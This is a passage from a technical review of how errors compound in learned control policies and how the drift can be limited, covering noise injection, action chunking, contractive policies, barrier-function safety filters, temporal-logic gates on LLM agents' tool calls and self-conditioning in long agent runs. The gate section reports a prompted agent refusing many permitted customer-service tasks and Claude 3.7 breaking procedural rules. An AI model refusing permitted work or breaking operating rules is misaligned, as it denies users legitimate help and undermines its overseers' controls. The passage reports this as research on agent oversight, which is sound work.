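where K depends on the system and the policies but not on H. The growth is therefore at most linear in H. The theorem requires the expert to keep the system incrementally stable. The system, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. This doesn't conflict with the exponential lower bound for unstable systems, which applies to learners that see only undisturbed recordings.

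Plain random noise is enough because it enters through the actions, which is also the only way a policy's mistakes affect the state. The noise therefore spreads the recordings most in the directions where action errors push the system furthest off course. It adds little variation in the other directions, but action errors have little effect there either, so the policy doesn't need to match the expert everywhere around the path.

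The undisturbed half of the recordings matters too. In one of the paper's examples, the state changes according to x ← x + u and the expert plays u = −x, which brings the state to zero in one step and keeps it there. With noise, each recorded state after the first is the latest disturbance. If x has many dimensions, almost all such disturbances have nearly the same size, so the noisy recordings contain no examples close to zero. A policy can fit them perfectly and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert stays after its first step.

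Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on two standard simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a walking figure called Humanoid. The experts were existing policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted 300 steps. For every setting, the researchers trained five imitators and evaluated them on 100 separate runs. The noise levels on HalfCheetah were 0 (ordinary behaviour cloning), 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The highest level typically shifted each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

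Large enough noise substantially raised reward on HalfCheetah, to about the level of DAgger and of DART, a 2017 method that adapts the noise to the learner's errors. DAgger and DART each collected demonstrations in five rounds, with retraining between rounds, while noise injection collected all its data at once. Imitation failed badly when the training data contained the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones. The share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

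On Humanoid, a disturbed expert can fall, which ends the recording early. The researchers tried noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 and chose the highest at which the recordings still contained 80 per cent of the maximum number of steps. Simple noise helped reliably here, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's early policies and to DART shaping the noise too aggressively. As the falls show, the main practical limit of noise injection is that the expert must be able to recover from the disturbances. The researchers also doubt that uniform random noise suits highly dexterous tasks.

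### Action chunking

With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before taking another observation. This method needs no new data. It can reduce drift in systems where deviations shrink without correction, because the policy has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own deviations.

A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose a run starts a chunk of ℓ actions with a deviation e. After ℓ steps, the system's own stability has reduced this to at most C·ρ^ℓ·e. However, the policy saw the deviation when it planned the chunk, so its actions differ from those it would otherwise have chosen. Assume that it plans as if simulating a system that it keeps stable, with the same constants C and ρ, and let L limit how fast its actions change with the state. The difference in the k-th action is then at most L·C·ρ^(k−1)·e. Putting these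 differences into the definition of incremental stability gives

deviation after the chunk ≤ (C·ρ^ℓ + L·C²·ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1))·e

With C = 2, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the factor multiplying e is 5 for single actions, 0.78 for chunks of six and 0.08 for chunks of ten. The bound therefore permits the deviation to grow at every step with single actions, but guarantees that it shrinks from each chunk to the next with chunks of six.

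Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this mechanism, the total error is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the task is. The proof requires that the system be incrementally stable in open loop, that the policy's actions change only at a limited rate with the state, and that the chunk exceed a minimum length. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as C and L, so fairly short chunks can suffice. The planned actions must also come from an internally stable simulation of the kind just described, though the simulation doesn't need to be accurate. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this stability, but chunking still helped in their experiments, where they simply trained networks to predict several actions.

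One of these experiments used a six-dimensional system related to the one Simchowitz and colleagues had simulated. All the policies, with chunks of 1 to 16 actions, fitted the 100 training runs almost perfectly, and longer chunks again reduced error growth. This works only if the policy executes the chunk. If it predicts 16 actions but carries out only the first before predicting again, the lower bound still applies.

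The stability condition matters in practice. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which is unstable in open loop, because nothing corrects the body's motion until the policy receives its next observation. Robot arms often have a fast low-level controller that moves the gripper to the position the policy commands, so a small error in the command causes only a small error in the gripper's position. But no such controller acts on the objects that the gripper pushes or holds. This may help explain why Goyal found clear decay of action errors in so few states of manipulation tasks.

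### Why chunks help robots in practice

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, published in August 2026, offers a different explanation for the success of long chunks. Most robot policies see only the last one or two images, while human demonstrators also act on what they remember. Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps before grasping an object. A policy that sees two nearly identical images can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, so it may keep waiting until time runs out. If it plans the pause and the grasp as one chunk, it moves on to the grasp after the pause.

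To test this, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* compared policies trained on demonstrations from three experts in a simulated task, screwing a leg into a table top. The first expert was a program that based each action only on information also available to the policy. The second was the same program with hidden habits added, such as pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and the third was a human operator. Each expert supplied 200 demonstrations. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. Policies trained on the plain program did best with a new observation after every action, while those trained on the human or the program with hidden habits did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions between observations. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between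 scripted and human experts.

The researchers then used HG-DAgger to test the rival explanation, compounding error. If long chunks help mainly by limiting this error, training on corrections should make long chunks less necessary. For each program at each of five chunk lengths, the researchers ran the policy until it had failed 50 times, and one person marked where each failure began. The scripted expert took over from that point, and the researchers added 40 of its corrections to the training data. After three such rounds, which required 1,500 marked failures in total, the best chunk length was slightly shorter for the plain program and had not noticeably changed for the program with hidden habits.

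The corrections fixed ordinary mistakes, such as missing the socket, but didn't stop the policy from repeatedly lining up the leg, because they came from an expert with the same hidden habits. A separate test with noise injection also showed no clear shift towards shorter chunks, but it is hard to interpret because, when a policy learns to predict whole chunks, the later actions in a noisy recording respond to disturbances that the policy couldn't have foreseen from the first image.

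The amount of training data mattered more. With 100 demonstrations from the plain program, the best policy executed four actions before making a new observation, but with 200 or more, it was best to make one after every action.

These findings do not contradict the chunking theorem. The theorem shows that chunks can limit the growth of errors in a stable system, but it does not determine how large those errors are in a given task. The exponential lower bound that makes chunking necessary applies only to simple policies, and the diffusion policies trained in the August study can fall outside it. The HG-DAgger test covers only one simulated task.

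The two groups disagree more directly over a task called Tool Hang. Zhang and colleagues used a deterministic expert whose actions depended only on the current state, and gave the imitators full information about that state. Executing several actions at a time, known as chunking, still raised the success rate considerably. The August study suggests that the small training set of 50 or 100 runs may explain this. It also points out that the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time and that the researchers kept only the successful runs. Selecting runs by their outcome can make the remaining actions appear to depend on the past, even if the expert's didn't. Zhang and colleagues accept that chunking can also help with pauses in demonstrations.

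Lazzati and colleagues provide evidence that hidden habits do not fully explain the benefit of chunking. Across the 90 tasks of their main benchmark, this benefit had little correlation with how much better an older image predicted human actions than the current image did. Chunking helped a lot on several tasks where the current image predicted the actions about as well as an older one. However, this benchmark has only 50 demonstrations per task, so compounding error may matter more there than in the August study.

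Another experiment tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. These policies don't commit to a sequence of actions, so any advantage must come from the older image.

| Share of successful runs | Current image | Chunking | Delayed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-task benchmark | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

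Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to older states having had less time to accumulate errors, which makes them look more like the training data. For a class of deterministic systems in which small differences need not fade, they prove that errors can grow on the order of 2^H when a policy uses the current state. With either a delay or a chunk of k steps, the growth is at most of order (k+1)^(H/k), provided the policy can still predict the expert's actions accurately that far ahead. For H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about a million and (k+1)^(H/k) is 121.

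Delay alone recovered only about half of chunking's advantage on Tool Hang. A chunked policy also learns to predict each action from several past moments. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which several imperfect predictors partly cancel each other's errors. When they used the same chunked policy with random delays, success rose to 71.8 per cent, close to the result with ordinary chunks.

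### Slower reactions

Although executing actions in chunks helps, a policy can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk. In Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang experiment, a chunk of 32 actions lasted about a second and a half, and success declined once chunks exceeded a certain length. In the table-leg task of the August study, most failures of policies with long chunks came from missing the socket or continuing to screw in the leg while the table top slid away. These failures became rare when the policy took new observations more often, even though nothing in the scene moved on its own.

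Bidirectional Decoding (Liu et al., 2025) aims to let a policy check new observations more often without constantly changing its plan. While the robot is running, the method searches among several candidate chunks of actions and favours one that fits with the previous chunk. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* objects that methods of this kind still tie new actions to old ones. If an object has just slipped, the action most consistent with the old plan may be wrong.

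The researchers propose giving the policy a longer memory instead. A policy that sees the whole pause can tell when the pause should end, and it can still check a new image after every action. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time. The best policy with two images executed six actions at a time and succeeded 90.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested two tasks on a real two-armed robot: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small plastic bag.

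| Images the policy sees | Actions per look | Pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the best long-memory policy's lead over the best short-memory one is uncertain. But in both tasks, long chunks helped the policy that sees two images and hurt the one that sees eight. With 12 images, the best success rate fell to 75 per cent in both tasks, probably because longer histories vary more and the policy needs more data to learn from them.

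### Contractive policies

The guarantees so far depend on the training data or on the stability of the system being controlled. A contractive policy instead has convergence built into its structure. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, describe a policy that takes the robot's starting position and generates a planned path from it. For any two starting positions, the paths satisfy

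distance at time t ≤ α·e^(−γt)·(distance at the start)

where γ > 0 is the rate of convergence and α is a constant. This is the continuous-time counterpart of a correction rate above zero. It holds for every setting of the policy's parameters, so imperfect training can't destroy it. Training also differs from behaviour cloning, because the loss compares complete generated paths with the expert's paths, rather than comparing individual actions in the expert's states.

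Earlier stable policies guaranteed only that the robot would eventually reach its target, so it could stray far from the expert's path on the way. Abyaneh and colleagues compared their own method with two such policies and with behaviour cloning, using recorded handwriting movements and robot-arm demonstrations. The table gives the mean squared distance from the expert's path, first from starting points in the recordings and then from new ones nearby.

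| Policy | Handwriting, recorded start | Handwriting, new start | Robot arm, recorded start | Robot arm, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| Stable (SNDS) | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| Stable (SDS-EF) | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| Contractive | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

Behaviour cloning is nearly as accurate as the contractive policy from the recorded starting points, but from new ones its error is about 27 times as large on handwriting and 17 times on the robot arm. The upper limit the paper derives for the contractive policy's error is 0.49 for handwriting and 2.91 for the arm, not far above the measured values. These limits are not strict guarantees, because the calculation used an estimate of α from random samples.

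The guarantee applies to the planned path, and a separate low-level controller must make the robot follow it. The state in these experiments describes the robot, not the objects around it, so if someone moves a cup, the policy may reliably return to a path that leads to the cup's old position. Convergence can also be undesirable because it removes the influence of the starting state. When the demonstrations ended in different places, the policy converged to an average of those places.

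The more recent *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette et al., 2026) applies contraction more narrowly, to the series of steps by which a diffusion policy produces a single action. Small inaccuracies can accumulate over these steps. An additional term in the training loss encourages nearby sequences of steps to converge, so that different random starting points lead to more similar actions.

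On a set of tasks for learning from recorded data, this raised the average score to 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the best alternative. On simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 0.90 compared with 0.88, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The advantage was clearer with only a tenth of the data. But the robot's state stays fixed while the policy produces an action, so this kind of contraction doesn't limit how the action changes when the robot moves off course. In the recurrence, it can lower c, but it doesn't guarantee that a is below 1.

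## Keeping the state inside a permitted set

DAgger, noise injection and contractive policies are all meant to make a policy correct its own errors. A safety filter leaves the trained policy unchanged and checks each proposed action before the system executes it. If the action would take the system out of a permitted set of states, the filter changes or blocks it. The policy then doesn't have to correct its own errors, but the designers need a definition of the permitted set, a model of what each action does, and some assurance that an acceptable action always exists.

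### Why checking the next step is not enough

Suppose a car is 10 metres behind a stopped lorry and travelling at 8 metres per second. At the start of each second, it can reduce its speed by up to 2 metres per second, and it holds the new speed for the rest of that second. A state is permitted if the gap to the lorry is zero or more. With full braking, the car covers 6 metres in the first second, which leaves a permitted gap of 4 metres. It covers those 4 metres in the next second and hits the lorry in the third, because it is still moving at 2 metres per second. A check of only the next state would have allowed the first second of braking, although the collision was already unavoidable.

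An invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard notion of a control-invariant set, in which every state has some sequence of actions that keeps the system inside the set forever. For example, a car that needs 12 metres to stop is in such a set if the gap ahead is at least 12 metres, because full braking keeps the gap at least as long as the remaining braking distance. The set of permitted states is often not control-invariant, and a filter then has to keep the system inside a smaller set that is.

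### The barrier condition

A barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The filter accepts an action that leads from x to x′ only if

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

with γ between 0 and 1. If h measures the remaining margin, a single action may use up at most the fraction γ of it. After t steps the margin is still at least (1 − γ)^t times what it was at the start, so it never becomes negative. This works only if every state in the set has an action that meets the condition. For the car, the gap alone would be a bad choice of h, while the gap minus the braking distance would be a good one.

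When a proposal fails the test, the filter executes the nearest action that passes. *ProbeAct* (2026), a method for robot arms, uses the continuous-time counterpart of this test, in which h may decrease at a rate of at most γ·h. Its permitted set is everything outside a sphere around a place where the robot has failed repeatedly. If the proposed movement already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter is off while the robot grasps or carries something, because it would otherwise interfere with the contact the task requires.

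In the following example, the state is a single number x with a target of 0, and it changes according to

x′ = x + u + w

where u is the action and w a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The permitted set is |x| ≤ 1, the barrier is h = 1 − |x|, and γ = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.2, so at least 0.1 must remain after the step, which means |x′| ≤ 0.9. Since the disturbance may add 0.1, the filter needs |0.8 + u| ≤ 0.8. It therefore cuts a proposed action of +0.15 to 0.

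For any positive x, the same calculation limits the action to 0.4 − 0.5·x. Suppose the state starts at the target, a biased policy proposes +0.15 at every step, and the actual disturbance is zero, although the filter still allows for a nonzero one.

| Step | State x | Largest action allowed | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
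| 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The state settles at 0.8. Without the filter, it would have left the permitted set at step 7. The filter works as designed, but the system stays far from its target for the rest of the run because the barrier condition has no term for the target.

From step 4 onwards the state follows x′ = 0.5·x + 0.4, which is the recurrence from the lane example with a = 0.5 and c = 0.4. The filter makes deviations fade, but the state settles at c/(1 − a) = 0.8 instead of 0. A constant disturbance of +0.1 would move this resting point to the edge of the permitted set at 1, and one of −0.1 would move it to 0.6. Shrinking the permitted set to |x| ≤ 0.3 would lower the resting point to 0.1, but the filter would then overrule this policy at every step, in effect becoming the controller.

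### Inaccurate models and missing actions

If the designers had ignored the disturbance, the biased policy could have pushed the state almost to 1, and a disturbance of 0.1 would have carried it outside the permitted set. The filter's guarantee therefore depends on a correct bound on the model's errors. That bound is hard to obtain from data, for the same reason that recordings are a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a margin calibrated on the states one policy visited failed to predict safety under other policies. The same margin covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of model errors, depending on the policy. On a simulated quadrotor, the paper's filter prevented every violation of the constraints that had a barrier, but the system violated the constraints without one on 12.6 per cent of steps.

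A filter can also adjust its margin during the run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this for filters based on a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The method compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the new observation. When predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. Because the margin depends on past errors, it can still be too small for a sudden large error.

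Sometimes no acceptable action exists. Suppose the action in the example can't exceed 0.05 in size, while the disturbance can still reach 0.1. If the disturbance stays at +0.1, the best available action still lets x rise by 0.05 per step. No bounded set is invariant under those conditions, so no choice of h or γ helps, and the system needs a stronger actuator or smaller disturbances. Practical filters have a fallback for such cases, often an emergency stop, which is reasonable for an arm above a table but not for a drone, which would fall if its motors stopped.

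### Staying near the training data

The permitted set can also describe where the policy is reliable. A filter might then accept an action only if the state and action have an estimated density P of at least c in the training data. Kang and colleagues point out that this check fails in the same way as the check on the braking car. With c = 0.1, it accepts an action that has a density of 0.5 now, even if everything that can follow it passes through a density of 0.01. It also accepts an action that has a density of 0.2 and can be followed by actions that stay at 0.2.

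A Lyapunov density model instead assigns to each state s and action a the value

G(s, a) = min over later actions of max over time of −log P

which corresponds to the least familiar moment that lies ahead if all later actions are chosen as well as possible. In the example this moment has a density of 0.01 after the first action and 0.2 after the second, so the filter accepts only the second. The pairs with G ≤ −log c form a control-invariant set. Planning further ahead is no substitute, since Kang and colleagues construct, for every planning length, a data set on which a planner with the simple density check ends up where every action is almost unknown.

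The guarantee holds for an exact G, but a neural network has to learn G from the same limited data. Training usually discounts the distant future, so the guarantee weakens over time. For c = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.002, even if the network makes no errors. The type of data also matters. In an unstable two-dimensional example, recordings of random actions left only a tiny invariant set at high density, while recordings of a noisy stabilising controller preserved most of the high-density region.

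Kang and colleagues used the model to constrain a planner for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its goal with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one, like the stalled car in the driving benchmark.

Later work has pursued the same aim, mostly without the guarantee. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a barrier of this kind learned from camera images, and states that solving for the filtered action doesn't theoretically ensure that the system stays near its data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build the filter on a world model and treat unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. They show why this is necessary with a model that had little data about one danger zone. When a simulated car entered the zone, the model predicted that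 the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on the model detected no risk.

Seo and colleagues train several predictors of the next state and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A filter overrides the policy when it estimates that even the best later actions would lead to a known failure or to a state where disagreement exceeds a threshold. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting conditions. Without a filter, the robot failed in 41 per cent of runs, succeeded in 58 per cent and left 1 per cent unfinished. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, it failed in 30 per cent and succeeded in 68 per cent. With the full method, it failed in 20 per cent, succeeded in 72 per cent and left 8 per cent unfinished. A variant that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty lowered failures slightly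 more, to 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished. The statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, and Seo and colleagues don't claim that the whole system stays safe.

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) steers the policy back toward the demonstrations instead of stopping it at a boundary. It encodes the current camera image and measures its distance from the nearest demonstration image. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the action so that a learned model predicts a next state closer to the demonstrations. This adjustment is meant to lower *a* in the recurrence directly. The learned model also trains on runs of partly trained versions of the policy, which provide examples of deviations without human labelling.

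With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, steering raised success from 27 to 39 per cent on the simulated Tool Hang task and from 68 to 85 per cent on a task in which two arms hand over a hammer. A real robot that threads a belt around two pulleys succeeded in 75 per cent of 40 attempts with steering, compared with 55 per cent without it. The advantage on Tool Hang narrowed as the number of demonstrations approached the full set. Sun and Song say the method corrects only short, local deviations, so it can't bring back a robot that has strayed far.

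### Filters on robot policies

Collision avoidance is a more conventional use, and recent tests show how much the results depend on the filter's assumptions about the scene. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a discrete-time barrier filter around a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter must treat every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is meant to touch. Park and colleagues found that one component of the model's internal attention indicates that object reliably enough for the filter to update the target and the obstacles at every step. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

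| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Safe success, fixed obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe success, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Obstacle tracked | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

Safe success means finishing the task without touching an obstacle. When the obstacle moved, the filter with the outdated position was hardly better than no filter, although its barrier condition was mathematically the same as the tracking filter's. Even the tracking filter allowed collisions in about a quarter of runs. One likely reason is that it models only the gripper, not the rest of the arm. It can also choose the wrong target and so remove the wrong object from the list of obstacles.

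A filter can cause the drift it is meant to limit. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue that a barrier filter pushes the robot sideways into positions that no demonstration contains, where the policy hasn't learned how to continue. Their alternative keeps the robot on the policy's planned path and only slows it down. Before each small step, the system checks that the robot could still stop along this path without touching anyone, wherever a nearby person might move within assumed speed limits. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The states in which the robot is at rest thus serve as the invariant set. Slowing down doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs, because the policy receives only images and joint positions, not speeds.

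In three simulated tasks with a moving object, the barrier filter reduced average success to 4 per cent. Success with braking was 69 to 72 per cent, about the same as the 70 per cent reached by the same control software with braking turned off. On a real robot that sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, success was 43 per cent with the barrier filter and 80 per cent with braking. Across all the real tasks, the unprotected policies violated the safety limits in 56 per cent of time steps. With braking, Römer and colleagues observed no violations, and task success was almost the same. Braking suits obstacles that go away. If a box permanently blocks the path, the robot waits in front of it, a case the researchers leave to future work.

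The developers of a competing method ran these comparisons and tested only one barrier filter, so the results don't show that barrier filters generally ruin a policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), several barrier filters preserved the success rate of a policy that lifts an open bag, at least from one of the starting conditions. A filter that rarely intervenes is unlikely to push the system into states that are unfamiliar to the policy.

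### Rules that are hard to write as a set of states

Staying out of a marked zone is easy to express as a condition on positions, but not spilling the contents of a bag is much harder to express, because no one can list the arrangements of bag and gripper that lead to a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier on examples of failure and uses it to define the forbidden set within a world model. In one experiment the model describes each state with 544 numbers, far too many to calculate exactly which states are still recoverable, so the method uses a learned approximation. The resulting filter depends on both a learned forbidden set and learned predictions, and an error in either can let a failure through.

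*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes its constraint as a sentence. In a block-stacking test, the filter usually guided the gripper to the cube that the sentence required, but the robot finished the stack much less often because many failures happened after it had reached the right cube.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Under "No refund before approval", a refund is allowed in some runs and forbidden in others. But the state can include whether approval has occurred, and then the rule again describes a set of permitted states.

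### Rule-based gates for language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this idea to agents that act through tool calls. The designers write each rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Software converts the rule into a small automaton whose state records the relevant part of the history. Each rule belongs to a contract, which also states what the agent may assume about its environment. Before a tool runs, the gate checks simple facts about the proposed call, such as the tool's name, the amount of money or the number of earlier calls, and updates the automata. If the call would make the rule impossible to satisfy, whatever happens next, the gate blocks it and returns a short explanation to the agent. For example, if a contract limits refunds to $42, the gate blocks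 a call for $50 before it reaches the payment system.

Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on customer-service tasks in seven domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The written procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
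| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

A written procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, and it refused more of them as the procedure grew longer. With more than nine constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks. On a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent because their verdict doesn't depend on the model. Task completion did depend on the model, and fell from 90 to 68 per cent with the weaker one.

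The same contracts can be used to score finished runs. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. It completed no task four times without breaking a procedural rule. Much of this came from one rule against messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rose to between 19 and 59 per cent. An evaluation of outcomes alone would have missed all of these violations.

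The gate can't enforce some obligations by blocking actions. If every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, an unfinished run can't violate the rule, because the confirmation may still come. The gate can remind the agent at the end of the session and record a failure if no confirmation follows. A stricter rule, such as "the next action after a refund must be the confirmation", lets the gate block any other action at that point.

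Because the gate checks each contract separately, it can also allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable, as with the braking car. Suppose that this strict rule applies together with a limit of five confirmations per session, and that the agent has already sent five. Another refund violates neither rule, so the gate allows it. The strict rule then requires a sixth confirmation, which the limit forbids. Xiao and colleagues check the library of contracts for contradictions in advance, but that check doesn't flag these two rules because they are compatible in most runs. To prevent this, the gate would have to treat the rules as a single condition and check whether the agent can still satisfy all of them.

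The gate also can't check facts that don't appear in the tool calls. It can't tell whether a polite message is misleading, and it relies on the surrounding software to report events correctly. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A care robot's plan can be checked against the residents' rest periods before the robot sets off. Checking whether a corridor is passable requires sensor data, and the robot's speed can only be checked while it moves. They accept that one component could perform all three checks in turn, so their argument is mainly about when to check. Their layers provide probabilistic guarantees of compliance, as does the related framework Agent Behavioral Contracts.

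### Does projection bound the drift?

*Controlled Agentic AI Systems* (Miller, 2026) describes a "governance operator" that executes permitted proposals unchanged, replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action, and uses a preset safe action if nothing is permitted. Miller argues more broadly that filters of this kind produce "bounded decision drift" without destabilising the system. Decision drift here means the distance between the proposed action and the executed one at a single step, not a departure that develops over a run.

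The proof uses the well-known fact that projection onto a closed, convex set is non-expansive, meaning that moving two proposals to their nearest permitted points never increases the distance between them. This guarantee requires convexity. For example, a robot that must pass an obstacle on one side or the other might be permitted only actions of at most −1 or at least 1. Proposals of −0.01 and 0.01 would then move to −1 and 1, increasing the distance between them from 0.02 to 2.

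The property also applies to two proposals in the same state, whereas drift concerns states that differ. In the worked example, the policy proposes +0.15 at both x = 0.6 and x = 0.8, but the filter executes 0.1 at the first and 0 at the second because the permitted actions depend on x.

Even when the set of permitted actions is convex and the same in every state, the trajectory can grow without limit. In the unstable row of the lane example, the deviation follows e(t+1) = 1.05·e(t) + u. If permitted actions are at most 0.01 in size and a biased policy proposes 0.02 at every step, the projection cuts each action to 0.01. The decision drift stays at 0.01 and every executed action is permitted, yet the deviation reaches 26 metres after 100 steps.

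More generally, suppose that one step of the system multiplies a difference between two states by at most A and a difference between two actions by at most B, and that the policy's action changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. The gap between two runs then grows by a factor of at most A + B·L per step. A non-expansive projection doesn't increase this factor, but it can't guarantee that the factor is below 1. Miller's stability argument bounds the difference after one step and then assumes that the system is stable under bounded disturbances, so its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. A barrier condition on the state avoids the problem because it restricts which states an action can lead to, not only which actions are available.

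Miller's simulations don't support the stronger claims either. Miller states in the abstract that projection consistently outperforms a simple gate, which replaces forbidden actions with the preset safe one. In the reported results, the system violated a constraint on every step without governance, on 83 per cent of steps with projection and on 3 per cent with the gate. Projection also changed the actions more, by an average of 12.7 units compared with 10.4 for the gate. An exact projection onto a non-empty permitted set would have produced no violations. Miller attributes these violations to approximate solvers and to constraints that are non-convex or involve several agents at once, but the proof doesn't apply under those conditions.

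The gate's 3 per cent violation rate reflects complete failure in one run out of thirty. The published mean and standard deviation are possible only if the system violated a constraint at every step of that run and at no step of the other twenty-nine.

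## How language-model agents drift during a long task

A gate in front of an agent's tools can block a bad action, but it doesn't change the model, whose proposed actions can get worse as a run goes on. A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives a text containing its instructions and a record of the run so far, and it produces the next message or tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the text, and passes the text back to the model. Late in a run, much of the model's input is therefore its own earlier output.

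An early error can do lasting damage through the environment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a database table without excluding deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals come out too high even if the agent makes no further mistake. Errors in the text history may also make the next mistake more likely, because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before. In the recurrence e(t+1) = a·e(t) + c, the faulty table carries an old deviation forward, while a faulty history raises c, the new error added at each step.

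### Errors in the agent's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the text with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the word determines the next step and the dictionary supplies the facts, the task tests only whether the model can carry out the steps.

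Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even for the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Under the independent-error formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would reach that point at turn 69. The models' accuracy on individual turns instead fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake carried forward in the total didn't by itself lower later scores.

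The fall could still have come from the length of the text, since models often use long texts less reliably. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect in this condition, but they became steadily less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues describe this decline as sharp and call the effect self-conditioning.

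Some Qwen3 models, trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct results over likely continuations, or because the software removes old reasoning from the history, which leaves less for the model to imitate. Prompting a model without this training to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to check their previous total first didn't remove it either, because the checks filled up the available context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but most tasks depend on more of the history than a running total does.

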